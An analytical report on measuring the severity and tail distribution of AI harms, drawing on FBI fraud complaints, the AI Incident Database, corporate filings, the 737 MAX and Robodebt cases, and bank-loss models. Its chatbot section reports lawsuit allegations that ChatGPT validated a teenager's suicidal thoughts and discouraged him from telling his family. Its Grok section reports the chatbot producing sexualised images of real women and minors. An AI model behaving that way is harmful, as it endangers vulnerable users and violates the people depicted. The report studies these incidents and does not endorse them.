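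The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints directly from victims, so its data can include cases that the press never covered. It now receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, and according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the losses reported in 2025 passed $20 billion. This was the first edition to separate out complaints that refer to AI, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. There were 22,364 of them. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists techniques that include fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and videos of public figures or relatives.

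The averages below are losses divided by complaints. The figures for cyber-enabled fraud come from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The figures for cryptocurrency investment fraud and the AI-related total come from Security Point Break (2026), and the rest come from PPC Land.

| Complaints to IC3 in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
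| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
| Cyber-enabled fraud | about 453,000 | $17.7 billion | $39,100 |
| Cryptocurrency investment fraud | 61,559 | $7.2 billion | $117,400 |
| AI-related | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| AI-related, victims aged 60 or over | 3,143 | $352 million | $112,200 |

The average loss in AI-related complaints is about twice that of all complaints, but almost the same as that of cyber-enabled fraud. However, investment fraud makes up a larger share of the AI-related losses. It accounts for $632 million of them, or 71%, while iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts all investment fraud at $8.6 billion, about half of the cyber-enabled total. Since investment fraud tends to be expensive, AI-related cases may even involve smaller losses than others of the same type. Losses vary more with age than with the AI label.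 People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and reported 39% of the losses.

The seven frauds in the list, all of which reached the news, caused an average loss of $9 million, about 226 times the mean loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints. Arup and the Hong Kong bank account for 96% of the total, but the median loss, $870,000, is still 22 times the FBI's mean. The FBI category closest to the Arup case is business email compromise, in which a fraudster impersonates a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payments. AI-related losses in that category totaled $30.3 million for the year, only slightly more than Arup lost in one fraud.

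The FBI's total also limits how common very large losses can be. The 22,364 AI-related complaints add up to $893 million, so at most 89 of them, or 0.4%, can have involved $10 million or more. In the news list the share is two out of seven, at least 70 times as high. With an exponent of 0.22, the estimate at the lower threshold, about a fifth of all frauds above $10,000 would exceed $10 million. That fits the FBI's total only if fewer than about 430 of the complaints exceeded $10,000, which is hard to believe when the average complaint was for $40,000. The two largest news cases happened in Hong Kong in other years, so the populations differ, but the mismatch is a strong sign that news selection has distorted the list.

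The FBI's count of AI-related complaints is also imprecise. The FBI uses "AI related" as a tracking label for the tool used, always alongside a type of crime. It identifies these cases from victims' statements and keywords, according to a reply to The Register quoted by Shadow AI Watch. A victim who never realised that a voice was synthetic will not mention AI, so the FBI accepts that the number could be too low, iTnews reports. The number could also be too high, because someone who put money into a bogus "AI trading" scheme would probably use the keyword even if the fraudsters had used no AI, and investment schemes make up most of the losses. Many victims also never complain to anyone, as AARP, an American organisation for older people, says of the FBI's totals in general.

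A complaint is also a different unit from an incident. If a thousand people lose money to the same fake video, they can file a thousand complaints, while AIID editors might record one incident. With that caveat, the AIID had one fraud entry from anywhere in the world for every 169 AI-related complaints to the FBI. Losses that companies keep quiet may appear in neither the AIID nor the FBI's data.

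Totals and averages are not enough to estimate the exponent of the tail. The FBI could make that possible without identifying any victim by publishing how many AI-related complaints reported losses above $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. The formula used earlier for rating levels would then apply to actual dollar amounts from more than twenty thousand cases, and the three counts would show more about the tail of AI fraud than all the news reports in the AIID.

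### A break in the deepfake count

Public claims about deepfake fraud are mostly based on the number of cases. In *AI Incident Roundup*, a post on the AIID's blog, Atherton (2026) called such fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline that described fraud on an industrial scale and attributed this to a "study". Abraham and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that the public wants such judgements and that there is a responsibility to make them well. Their deepfake case study covers 296 AIID incidents, with 1,114 reports, from March 2017 to September 2025.

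The study needs a measure of deepfake use, comparable to miles driven for self-driving cars, but no agency counts how often people make deepfakes. It instead uses stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Any user can star a project to bookmark it. Abraham and colleagues added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date. They then used a regression to predict the number of incidents each month from this index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time. They defined excess risk as the logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted incidents, and ran an algorithm that looks for dates when its average level shifts.

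The main shift came in March 2022. The AIID had 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before then and 6.5 a month afterwards. Excess risk stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months. The study describes the harm as endemic, meaning persistently high.

The AIID has many more deepfakes than it used to, but the date of the rise is much less certain. The raw counts surged only in 2023. The study connects the March 2022 break with the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but according to its own list of tools, Roop set off a viral explosion in 2023. When Abraham and colleagues varied the half-life of the stars, the break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. With a finer division of the same data, the high period starts in January 2023.

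GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure. A gang can use one copy of a tool thousands of times without adding a star, thousands of programmers can star it out of curiosity and never make a deepfake, and commercial voice-cloning services have no stars to count. In the last eight months of the data, the AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period, yet excess risk was close to its long-run average. Abraham and colleagues say it is an open question whether the danger had returned to normal or the stars had grown faster than the incidents. The time trend also makes the result harder to interpret, because the regression treats a steady acceleration as expected and removes it from the signal.

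One of the study's policy findings is that a TikTok rule change in August 2020 significantly reduced risk, based on a comparison of the three months before the change with the three months after. At 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, those six months would contain only one or two incidents, which is too few to support a claim about the policy's effect.

The more serious limitation for measuring severity is that the method weights every incident equally. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an early academic demonstration counts as much as an international fraud worth millions. If the number of frauds rose tenfold while the average loss fell to a tenth, the method would still find a dramatic break, even though victims' total losses would be unchanged.

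### Corporate silence

Companies usually know what an incident cost them, and those listed on American stock exchanges must report regularly to investors. Chincholikar and Chawla checked how many AIID incidents an investor could find in those reports. They took 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies that had developed or used the AI system. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the next twelve months.

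The filings described only four incidents (1.3%) in enough detail for a reader to identify them. For three more, the company mentioned a lawsuit or investigation that followed but didn't describe the incident clearly. For 278, the filings contained general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, usually matching only one of the two. For the remaining 22, they contained nothing related.

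The count of four to seven is fairly reliable. A second coder disagreed with the classification of all three lawsuit cases, so Chincholikar and Chawla treat seven as an upper bound. They also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents without using search terms and found no missed disclosures. Because the sample was only 40 incidents, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7.2%, which would add about 22 disclosures and bring the share to roughly 9%.

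This is not necessarily concealment. American securities law requires companies to disclose what is material, which roughly means what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For uncertain events, companies weigh the probability against the size of the effect. No general rule required them to report AI incidents in these years. The study rates 215 of the 307 incidents as limited in severity, and many AIID entries are things like a chatbot's wrong answer. Materiality also depends on the size of the company. Alphabet has annual revenue of more than $300 billion, so a loss as large as Arup's would be less than 0.01% of it. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that their result is not evidence of unlawful silence.

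Companies disclosed two of the 42 incidents rated severe. This doesn't necessarily weaken the reply, because the study rates severity by harm to people, while materiality concerns harm to investors. A death that leads to a modest settlement can be severe but immaterial. The data also don't show whether companies disclose severe incidents more readily. Companies disclosed 4.8% of severe incidents and 1.9% of limited ones, but chance could easily produce that difference. With seven disclosures in all, the test would have detected a true threefold difference less than a quarter of the time.

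The filings are little help in estimating the tail, even where companies did disclose. Only two of the 307 incidents, those at Zillow and Cruise, came with a monetary amount. Both amounts are so large that nothing can be inferred from them about less costly incidents, and both measure what the company spent or wrote off. The Cruise figure, for example, is the cost of restructuring a business and does not include a value for the injuries of the pedestrian whom the car dragged.

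The study also leaves out most deepfake fraud. It matches incidents to the companies behind an AI system, and it excluded 398 incidents whose records named only individuals or generic actors, a description that fits anonymous scammers. The company that loses the money is a victim and would seldom count as a match. It is therefore still unknown whether listed companies stay quiet about their own deepfake losses. The study also can't detect incidents that never became public, because every case in the sample was already in the AIID. Detecting such incidents was the strength of the earlier research on cyber-attacks that outsiders discovered.

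Insurers may hold better figures, because a claim has to state an amount. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with contributors from several insurers, calls for a shared incident database that would combine public records with policyholders' private data. Claims would still omit uninsured victims, such as the woman who sent $15,000 to save her daughter. Claims that involve AI may also be hard to identify. The report describes the risk from AI agents as "largely unpriced and invisible", since most of the cover comes from cyber, professional and general liability policies that never mention AI. An insurer that pays for a fraudulent transfer under such a policy may have no reason to record that the voice on the telephone was synthetic.

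## The largest events and what counts as one AI incident

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same type crashed, killing 157. On both flights a faulty sensor overstated the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, causing flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. The AIID records both crashes as a single entry, Incident 3. A fatal road crash usually kills one person, so an entry with 346 deaths can account for more deaths than hundreds of others combined. The tail of the severity distribution can therefore depend on whether the database includes the 737 MAX crashes and whether it counts them as one incident or two.

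### Whether MCAS is AI, and how the databases count the crashes

MCAS acted when the measured angle passed a threshold. Public accounts describe it as a fixed control rule that engineers wrote, with no learning from data. A CSET note in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 3* calls it unclear whether the software relied on machine learning or on "sophisticated rules". The machine-written explanation in the OECD monitor's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) counts MCAS as AI because it makes automated decisions based on sensor data, a criterion that a thermostat also meets.

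Atherton and McGregor take a position in between. Under their guide for AIID editors, an AI system may include rules, sensors and mechanical parts, but a capability such as prediction, perception or classification must play a meaningful role. One could argue either way about whether software that inferred from a sensor that the plane's nose was too high meets this definition.

The databases also count the crashes differently. The AIID's description covers only the Lion Air crash. The Ethiopian crash is listed below it as an unreviewed "variant", the AIID's term for a closely similar event. A later Japanese copy of the page, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 3*, includes a 2026 news report that gives the full toll of 346. Its description still gives 189, so an analyst who relied on descriptions would miss the 157 deaths in the Ethiopian crash.

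Adding up deaths across entries in the OECD monitor risks counting the same deaths twice. OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020) concerns allegations that Boeing employees misled regulators, while the entry quoted above concerns tests of the redesigned software. Both entries cover the same two crashes, so adding their deaths together gives 692 instead of 346.

Incident 3 has a rating of 4 out of 5 for direct physical harm in the MIT tracker's export, part of which Giudici and colleagues reproduce. That rating fits the range of about a hundred to a million deaths on MIT FutureTech's scale. It would be 4 whether the entry stood for 157, 189, 346 or 692 deaths, so the ratings don't show the disagreement about how to count the crashes.

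### Deaths with and without the largest entry

None of the databases appears to publish a total number of deaths, but their ratings give some idea of how much of that total the two crashes would account for. CSET's early scheme covered 100 incidents, including the crashes (Incident 3), and eight of the 100 involved a death. The other seven would have had to average about 49 deaths each to match the crashes.

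The MIT tracker gives an approximate upper limit on the number of fatal incidents. The severity score that Giudici and colleagues report for direct physical harm implies an average rating of about 1.14 across 1,498 incidents, so the ratings total about 207 points more than if every incident were rated 1. A fatal incident should be rated at least 3, which adds at least two of those points. So at most about 100 incidents besides Incident 3 can have a rating that implies a death, unless many others are rated 0.

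Suppose there are exactly 100 other fatal incidents, of which 97 killed one person each and three killed 12, 15 and 25 people. These figures are invented but stay within the limit. The table adds the 737 MAX crashes to these incidents in different ways and estimates α from the incidents with at least ten deaths, using the Hill formula with the correction for whole numbers.

| Treatment of the crashes | Total deaths | Share in the largest incident | Estimate of α |
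|---|---|---|---|
| Left out because MCAS is not AI | 149 | 17% | 1.81 |
| Lion Air crash only | 338 | 56% | 0.86 |
| Two separate incidents | 495 | 38% | 0.67 |
| One merged incident | 495 | 70% | 0.76 |
| Both crashes entered twice | 841 | 41% | 0.57 |

The crashes account for 70% of all deaths when they are in the database. Leaving them out moves the estimate of α from below 1 to well above 1, so whether the fitted distribution has a finite mean depends on how "AI" is defined. Merging the crashes into one incident has a smaller effect. It raises α, because removing one very large incident from the list outweighs making the largest incident larger. All five estimates are very uncertain because they depend on only three to five incidents above the threshold.

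How editors count AI use in war could affect the totals even more. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) classifies targeting systems and autonomous weapons as AI designed to cause harm, and notes reports of their use in the conflicts involving Ukraine and Israel. If an editor entered all AI-assisted targeting in one war as a single incident, that entry could include more deaths than all the others combined, though many of those people might have died without the AI.

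### Rules for merging and splitting

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools records from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. Like the AIID, it explicitly counts one harmful event or one continuous episode, including its legal and regulatory aftermath, as one incident. A language model decides which records describe the same incident and is instructed to keep similar but separate events apart, so the two crashes would probably count as two incidents.

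When a match is uncertain, the model keeps the records separate, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate whereas "a wrong merge erases an incident". This is sensible for finding out what kinds of incident occur. But for estimating the tail of the severity distribution, a duplicate can be as damaging as a wrong merge if it adds a second copy of the largest event, as in the last row of the table.

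Pooling databases also gives the most influence to the one with the most entries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 (86%) came from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AIID. The analysis covers events with a credible worst-case risk as well as those with plausible harm. Its coders often disagreed about which incidents to flag as worst cases (kappa of 0.58), despite applying the same scheme.

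What counts as one incident depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst estimating the danger of a single flight should count each crash separately, but one estimating how much harm a faulty design can do before someone withdraws it should count the crashes together, because the second aircraft took off with the same flaw.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to demand repayment of welfare benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight of the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then claimed benefits while unemployed would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout. The system could then bill them for benefits they had been fully entitled to.

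In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. A royal commission heard about suicides that relatives linked to the debts.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, and foreign nationality could raise a claimant's risk score. Small errors in paperwork often led officials to demand that parents repay everything they had received. The Dutch government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000, or at least €1.2 billion in total. Many children ended up in foster care, and the cabinet resigned in 2021.

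The AIID has one entry for each scandal (numbers 57 and 101). The table shows how the financial ratings on MIT FutureTech's scale would change if each victim had a separate entry. The dollar conversions are rough, and the Dutch row uses minimum compensation because the families' actual losses are unknown.

| Case | Amount | As one incident | As one incident per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, money collected | A$751 million | $540 million, level 4 (severe) | $1,400, level 1 (negligible) |
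| Dutch scandal, minimum compensation | €1.2 billion | $1.3 billion, level 4 (severe) | $33,000, level 2 (minor) |

Splitting Robodebt by victim would add about 381,000 incidents to the bottom of the severity distribution and none to the tail, while the total harm would stay the same. Rating each one "negligible" would also be misleading, since $1,400 is a large sum for a person living on benefits.

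The Dutch incident is also hard to date. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the problematic algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into care. AIID editors normally date such an incident by its first known harm, so years of damage are counted in a single year. An analyst looking for trends in severity would see a jump in that year and none of the harm that came later.

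### Whether a simple rule can cause an AI incident

Robodebt's calculation did not require AI, and a clerk could have done it on paper. The preamble to the EU's AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. This would rule out Robodebt and probably MCAS, but not the Dutch model, which learned from data.

The AIID's test of what would have happened without the system favours including Robodebt. Australian officials had previously carried out about 20,000 such reviews a year, and at one stage the automated system started about that many every week. Income averaging was an unlawful policy whether people or computers did the calculations, but officials could not have applied it to so many people by hand. This shows only that automation mattered, and editors must still decide whether the automation was AI.

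The model in the Dutch scandal was clearly AI, but strict repayment rules and officials' suspicion of parents caused much of the harm, and Paeth and colleagues attribute the false accusations only "in part" to the algorithm. Counting the full €1.2 billion as AI harm therefore overstates AI's contribution, but leaving it all out ignores the model's role in selecting families. No database divides the amount between causes.

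*Whose Risks Count?* excludes generic IT failures unless the record's summary describes AI as part of how the system works. Whether Robodebt, a half-billion-dollar incident, counts among the largest incidents may therefore depend on whether a journalist or editor called the system "AI" or "automated".

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Flight recorders let investigators reconstruct what MCAS did, but no comparable evidence can show whether a person would have died by suicide without a chatbot. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed, despite Character Technologies' argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided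 whether the chatbot had caused his death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025, writing that Adam had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years, that he had broken the terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also faced seven new lawsuits that month, four of them over suicides.

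The AIID records allegations, so it can include these deaths without resolving the dispute. The OECD's definition can include them too, because it covers indirect harm. CSET's definition is stricter because it requires a direct link, and an annotator could reasonably find such a link in one case but not in another. Paeth and colleagues warn that such counterfactual questions may be impossible to answer.

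This uncertainty matters because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. If users die by suicide at about the global average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be some 72,000 suicides a year among all 800 million even if ChatGPT had no effect. A link between a death and a chatbot therefore doesn't by itself show that the chatbot caused the death. But if ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, roughly twice as many as the 737 MAX crashes, and if it lowered their risk by 1%, it would prevent as many. In either case, the databases would contain only the few deaths that led to a lawsuit or a news story.

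When the cause is disputed, an analyst could weight each death by the probability that the chatbot caused it. Ten deaths with a probability of 30% each would count as three. This gives the right expected total but can misstate the chance of a very large event. If the deaths share one suspected design flaw, the flaw may have contributed to nearly all ten or to none. Treating them as separate incidents hides the possibility that a single product failure killed ten people.

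### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, let users produce sexualised images of real women and minors. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. At that rate, Grok would have produced about 160,000 images a day, and as many every 15 minutes as the AIID had incidents in September 2026.

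The developer's replies suggest different views of what had gone wrong. X, the social network where people posted many of the images, warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The warning implies that each image is a separate misuse by a user. But xAI also changed the product by restricting image generation to paying subscribers and, it said, blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The governments of Malaysia and Indonesia also treated Grok as the problem and blocked it.

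Rules for what to merge into one incident differ in the same way. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create an incident for every image in a campaign. *Whose Risks Count?* tells its model to keep incidents distinct when different actors cause the same harm, which could mean a separate incident for each user. Counting by victim gives another number, because one woman may appear in hundreds of images.

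Whether the Grok episode appears in the tail depends on what counts as one incident. On MIT FutureTech's privacy scale, an entry for a single victim would be at level 2, and one entry for the whole episode would reach level 3 if it involved more than 1,000 people. Neither rating reflects how badly the images affected any one victim.

### Harms that never form an incident

Some harms are too slow or too widely spread to produce an event that an editor can record. Hoffmann mentions AI's energy use, students' overreliance on AI and the effects of AI companions on human relationships. Mylius told Booth that loss of privacy, erosion of rights and misinformation are less obvious in an individual incident, but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

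The ratings could miss a large loss that is spread across many people. Suppose a pricing algorithm overcharges 500 million customers by $2 each. The total loss is $1 billion, enough for level 4, but each customer's loss alone would be level 1 and too small for a newspaper to report. If a researcher discovers the overcharging in a statistical study, the AIID will normally record it as an issue rather than an incident, because the study describes a pattern without identifying individual events. The MIT tracker rates only incidents, so it would not rate the $1 billion loss.

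Editors sometimes make exceptions, as with Incident 348, which concerns a report that YouTube's algorithm disproportionately recommended content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues consider it unclear whether any individual viewer was directly harmed, even if such recommendations damage society. An entry like this records the problem but provides no obvious amount of harm to include in a severity distribution.

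Including the missing harms could make the tail of the distribution heavier or lighter, depending on how an analyst counted them. Entering each diffuse harm as one large total would make the tail heavier. Entering each person's loss separately would add hundreds of millions of tiny losses, which would far outnumber all the other entries. A distribution of sudden events therefore cannot represent the distribution of all AI harm, however complete the database becomes.

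### Broad and narrow definitions

A broad definition is useful for studying how institutions respond to harm. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 AIID incidents and argue that the database is valuable partly because it shows who does and does not accept responsibility after a failure. Contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. Robodebt belongs in a database used to study responsibility, because people facing a false debt need to know who is responsible for it, whether or not the software learned from data.

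Outsiders often cannot tell which techniques a system uses, as CSET's note on MCAS illustrates, so a narrow definition also makes inclusion depend on information that companies may keep secret. A definition that covers only advanced models can exclude serious harm. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and many of the incidents she reviewed involved systems built for a single task.

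However, a narrow definition has a strong advantage for forecasting, because extrapolating a tail assumes that future events will come from the same process as past ones. The 737 MAX crashes provide evidence about sensors, pilot training and aircraft certification, but little about how many people a chatbot or a deepfake could harm. A single tail exponent fitted to such different systems may describe none of them.

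A broad definition is also hard to apply consistently. If any automated decision based on sensor data qualifies, decades of failures in aircraft, factories, hospitals and power grids belong in the record, but the AIID does not cover them systematically. Its editors included MCAS after two crashes that made news around the world, while thousands of lesser failures in similar software never entered the database. Large events are therefore overrepresented under the broad definition, as they are in the news list of deepfake frauds.

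Editors could serve both purposes by recording each crash, victim or family separately where the evidence allows, with fields for the shared cause and for whether the system learned from data. An analyst could then count the 737 MAX crashes as one event, count them as two or leave them out, and publish the exponent for each choice.

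## Bank losses and data breaches as models for AI harm

Few AI incidents have a recorded cost, so some analysts turn to fields where thousands of losses do. They can borrow a method of correcting for missing reports, or a severity distribution that they assume AI harm will follow. Economists studying bank losses also had to estimate the tail of the severity distribution from events that had become public, so their work is a good place to look for a correction method.

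### A reporting curve for bank losses

An operational loss is money that a bank loses through failed processes, people or systems, or through outside events. Allfirst Financial, for instance, lost $691 million to a rogue trader. In the early 2000s, many banks had no database of their own losses. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) therefore used two commercial databases of losses above $1 million, which vendors had compiled from news reports, court filings and company filings. The paper kept only the American losses, excluded estimates and unsettled lawsuits, and converted the amounts to 2002 dollars. In both databases the median loss was $6 million, and about one loss in 20 exceeded $90 million.

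Their model assumes that the true losses above $1 million follow a power law. It gives each loss a hidden threshold, which the loss must exceed to enter a database. The threshold varies from case to case because disclosure depends on many things besides size, such as lawsuits, the type of business and the people who decide what to publish. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the threshold follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve, and that the threshold is independent of the loss. The probability that a loss of size x enters the database is then

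r(x) = 1 / (1 + (x₅₀/x)^β),

where x₅₀ is the size at which a loss has an even chance of being recorded. For losses far below x₅₀, this probability rises roughly as x^β, so β has the same meaning as in the earlier sections. The density of recorded losses is again r(x)·f(x)/C, and the economists look for the values of α, β and x₅₀ that make the recorded losses most probable.

This probability levels off as it approaches one, so the exponent of the recorded curve should change from α − β at small sizes to α at large sizes. This change makes it possible to estimate α and β separately.

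The two databases gave almost the same tail exponent, about 1.5. According to de Fontnouvelle and colleagues, a loss of $5 million had a 10% chance of being recorded, one of $86 million a 50% chance and one of $500 million an 80% chance. In the raw data, one loss in a hundred exceeded $300 million, but correcting for this uneven recording lowered that threshold to just over $20 million.

But these reporting probabilities do not match the databases well. They come from the published formula, which multiplies by the estimated parameter of 0.8. If the software instead divided by 0.8, as is common for logistic curves, β would be 1.25 and the reporting curve would be steeper. The table shows what each version implies, using a tail exponent of 1.54 and a threshold of $1 million.

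| | Published curve (β = 0.8) | Steeper curve (β = 1.25) | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recording a $5 million loss | 10% | 3% | |
| Median recorded loss | $2.3 million | $4.5 million | $6 million |
| Exceeded by 5% of recorded losses | $26 million | $85 million | $88 million and $93 million |
| Exceeded by 1% of recorded losses | $100 million | $300 million | over $300 million |

The steeper curve is much closer, so the published probabilities are probably wrong, although the tail exponent is not affected. The difference matters to anyone who borrows β from this study. On either curve, the databases contain a small share of the losses but a larger share of the money. The published curve implies that they contain about 5% of losses above $1 million and 17% of the total amount, while the steeper curve implies about 1.4% and 12%.

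### How far the correction can be trusted

The method attributes any bend in the recorded curve to reporting. If the true losses followed a lognormal, their curve would also bend, and the method would wrongly attribute part of that bend to a change in the reporting probability. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues assume that the true losses follow a power law. This assumption has some support, because their estimate showed no trend when they raised the lower limit from $1 million to various levels up to $10 million. But the model fits worst among the largest losses, which matter most. In one database the largest loss was about $3 billion, while the model predicted a maximum of $1.8 billion.

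The reporting curve can also only rise with severity. That is reasonable for large banks, which would struggle to hide a $500 million loss from investors and regulators, but it would be wrong for any harm that victims or companies conceal more often when it is severe.

Pooling different kinds of loss creates another difficulty. The recorded distribution varied significantly between lines of business, such as retail banking and trading. The losses themselves may have differed, or journalists and banks may have disclosed them differently. The economists tested both explanations and could not reject either. An analyst would face the same ambiguity if deepfake frauds and robotaxi crashes had different recorded exponents.

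To check their results, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues simulated a million years of losses and calculated how much capital a bank would need to survive all but the worst year in a thousand. A bank with 60 losses above $1 million a year would need $600 million if α was about 1.8 and $4 billion if it was about 1.3. They considered their results consistent with the $2 billion to $7 billion that some large banks had set aside. This is weak confirmation, because many banks had chosen their figure from the top down, without loss data. *Capital and Risk*, a revised version published in a journal in 2006, repeats the conclusion that the largest banks could need several billion dollars.

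The near-identical results from the two databases are also weaker evidence than they look, because the vendors used similar news sources. A better check would compare the public records with losses that journalists never saw. This is possible for large American banks, which now give the Federal Reserve detailed data on their operational losses for stress tests.

### What an AI version would need

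To apply this method to AI incidents, an analyst would need many more loss amounts than the nine in the previous list. The bend appears where reporting becomes likely, and only about one in 20 of the recorded bank losses was above x₅₀. If AI losses had a similar pattern, the analyst would need about a thousand incidents with known amounts to have 50 above that point. The incidents would also have to involve the same kind of harm, their loss amounts would have to be final, and journalists would have to cover them in much the same way throughout the period.

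Using the banks' β would avoid the need for a bend, but the answer would then depend on the value chosen, and there is no evidence that journalists cover deepfake fraud as they cover bank losses. The five deepfake frauds above $500,000 gave a recorded exponent of 0.52, which implies a distribution without a finite mean. Adding a β of 0.8 gives 1.32, at which the top 1% of frauds would account for about a third of the losses. Adding 1.25 gives 1.77, at which the top 1% would account for about 13%. With either addition, the distribution has a finite mean.

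Measuring the reporting curve directly would be safer. If the FBI published the number of AI-related complaints in several bands of loss, an analyst could divide the number of American frauds in the news in each band by the number of complaints. The result would show how the chance of coverage rises with the amount lost, without assuming that the true losses follow a power law. It would still omit frauds that victims never reported to the FBI or a journalist.

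### Data breaches and cyber losses

Studies of cyber incidents have larger samples but reach different conclusions about the tail. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found that the number of personal identities exposed in a data breach follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, which has no finite mean. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that a lognormal distribution described the size of breaches, and that breaches had not become larger or more frequent over about a decade. A lognormal also best fitted the financial losses in a collection of 84,373 cyber incidents, but only 3,978 of them (4.7%) had a known loss.

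Researchers disagree partly because they fit different sets of incidents. They usually fit a power law only to events above a threshold, while a lognormal can describe small and large events together. As with the wars and terrorist attacks discussed earlier, both curves may fit the recorded events adequately and differ mainly for events larger than any recorded.

The finding of no growth is compatible with both curves. With an exponent of 0.7, a dataset that grows to ten times as many breaches should have a largest breach about 27 times as big, even if the distribution never changes. News coverage of each new largest breach would then make the problem seem to be getting worse, even though a comparison of the whole distribution in early and late years would find no change.

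Whether the mean is finite also depends on the unit of harm. A breach of a hundred million records does not necessarily cost a hundred times as much as a breach of one million, because a company pays for one investigation and perhaps one lawsuit in either case. If cost grew with the square root of the number of records, an exponent of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for costs, and the mean cost would be finite even though the mean number of records was infinite. The same problem affects AI harms that databases count in images, accounts or users.

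Missing amounts are harder to assess, because nobody knows whether the 4.7% of incidents with a known loss are typical. Companies may be more likely to publish large losses, or courts may force them to. This selection affects a lognormal differently than a power law. If losses are lognormal and the chance that a loss of size x is known rises as x^β, the known losses are also lognormal with the same σ, but every percentile is too high by a factor of e^(βσ²). With a σ of 2 and a β of 0.5, that factor is about seven. The share of harm in the top 1% of incidents would still be correct, at 37%, because it depends only on σ.

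However, *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (Chong, Linders and colleagues, 2023) cites a more recent finding, by Dacorogna and colleagues (2023), that expected cyber losses are finite. The paper itself uses data from Advisen, a commercial provider, on 103,061 incidents from 1987 to September 2018. It estimates a separate probability and severity for each type of incident, such as a data breach or a ransomware attack, because insurers often set a separate limit and deductible for each.

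Those limits explain how insurers can cover losses with very heavy tails. Suppose losses start at $10,000 and a policy pays at most $1 million. With a tail exponent of 1.5, the average payment per loss would be $28,000. With an exponent of 0.7, it would be about $109,000, which is still finite. The policyholder, or the people whose data leaked, would bear whatever exceeded the limit. A working insurance market is therefore poor evidence that the total harm has a finite mean.

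### Lookalike distributions

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing a distribution from a similar process until enough AI data exist. The example is a warehouse that replaces its picking system with AI-driven robots. Existing data on mechanical picking systems provide the distribution of ordinary outcomes. The analyst then adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, whose size follows a heavy-tailed distribution:

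P(X ≤ x) = (1 − ε)·P(ordinary outcome ≤ x) + ε·P(extreme failure ≤ x).

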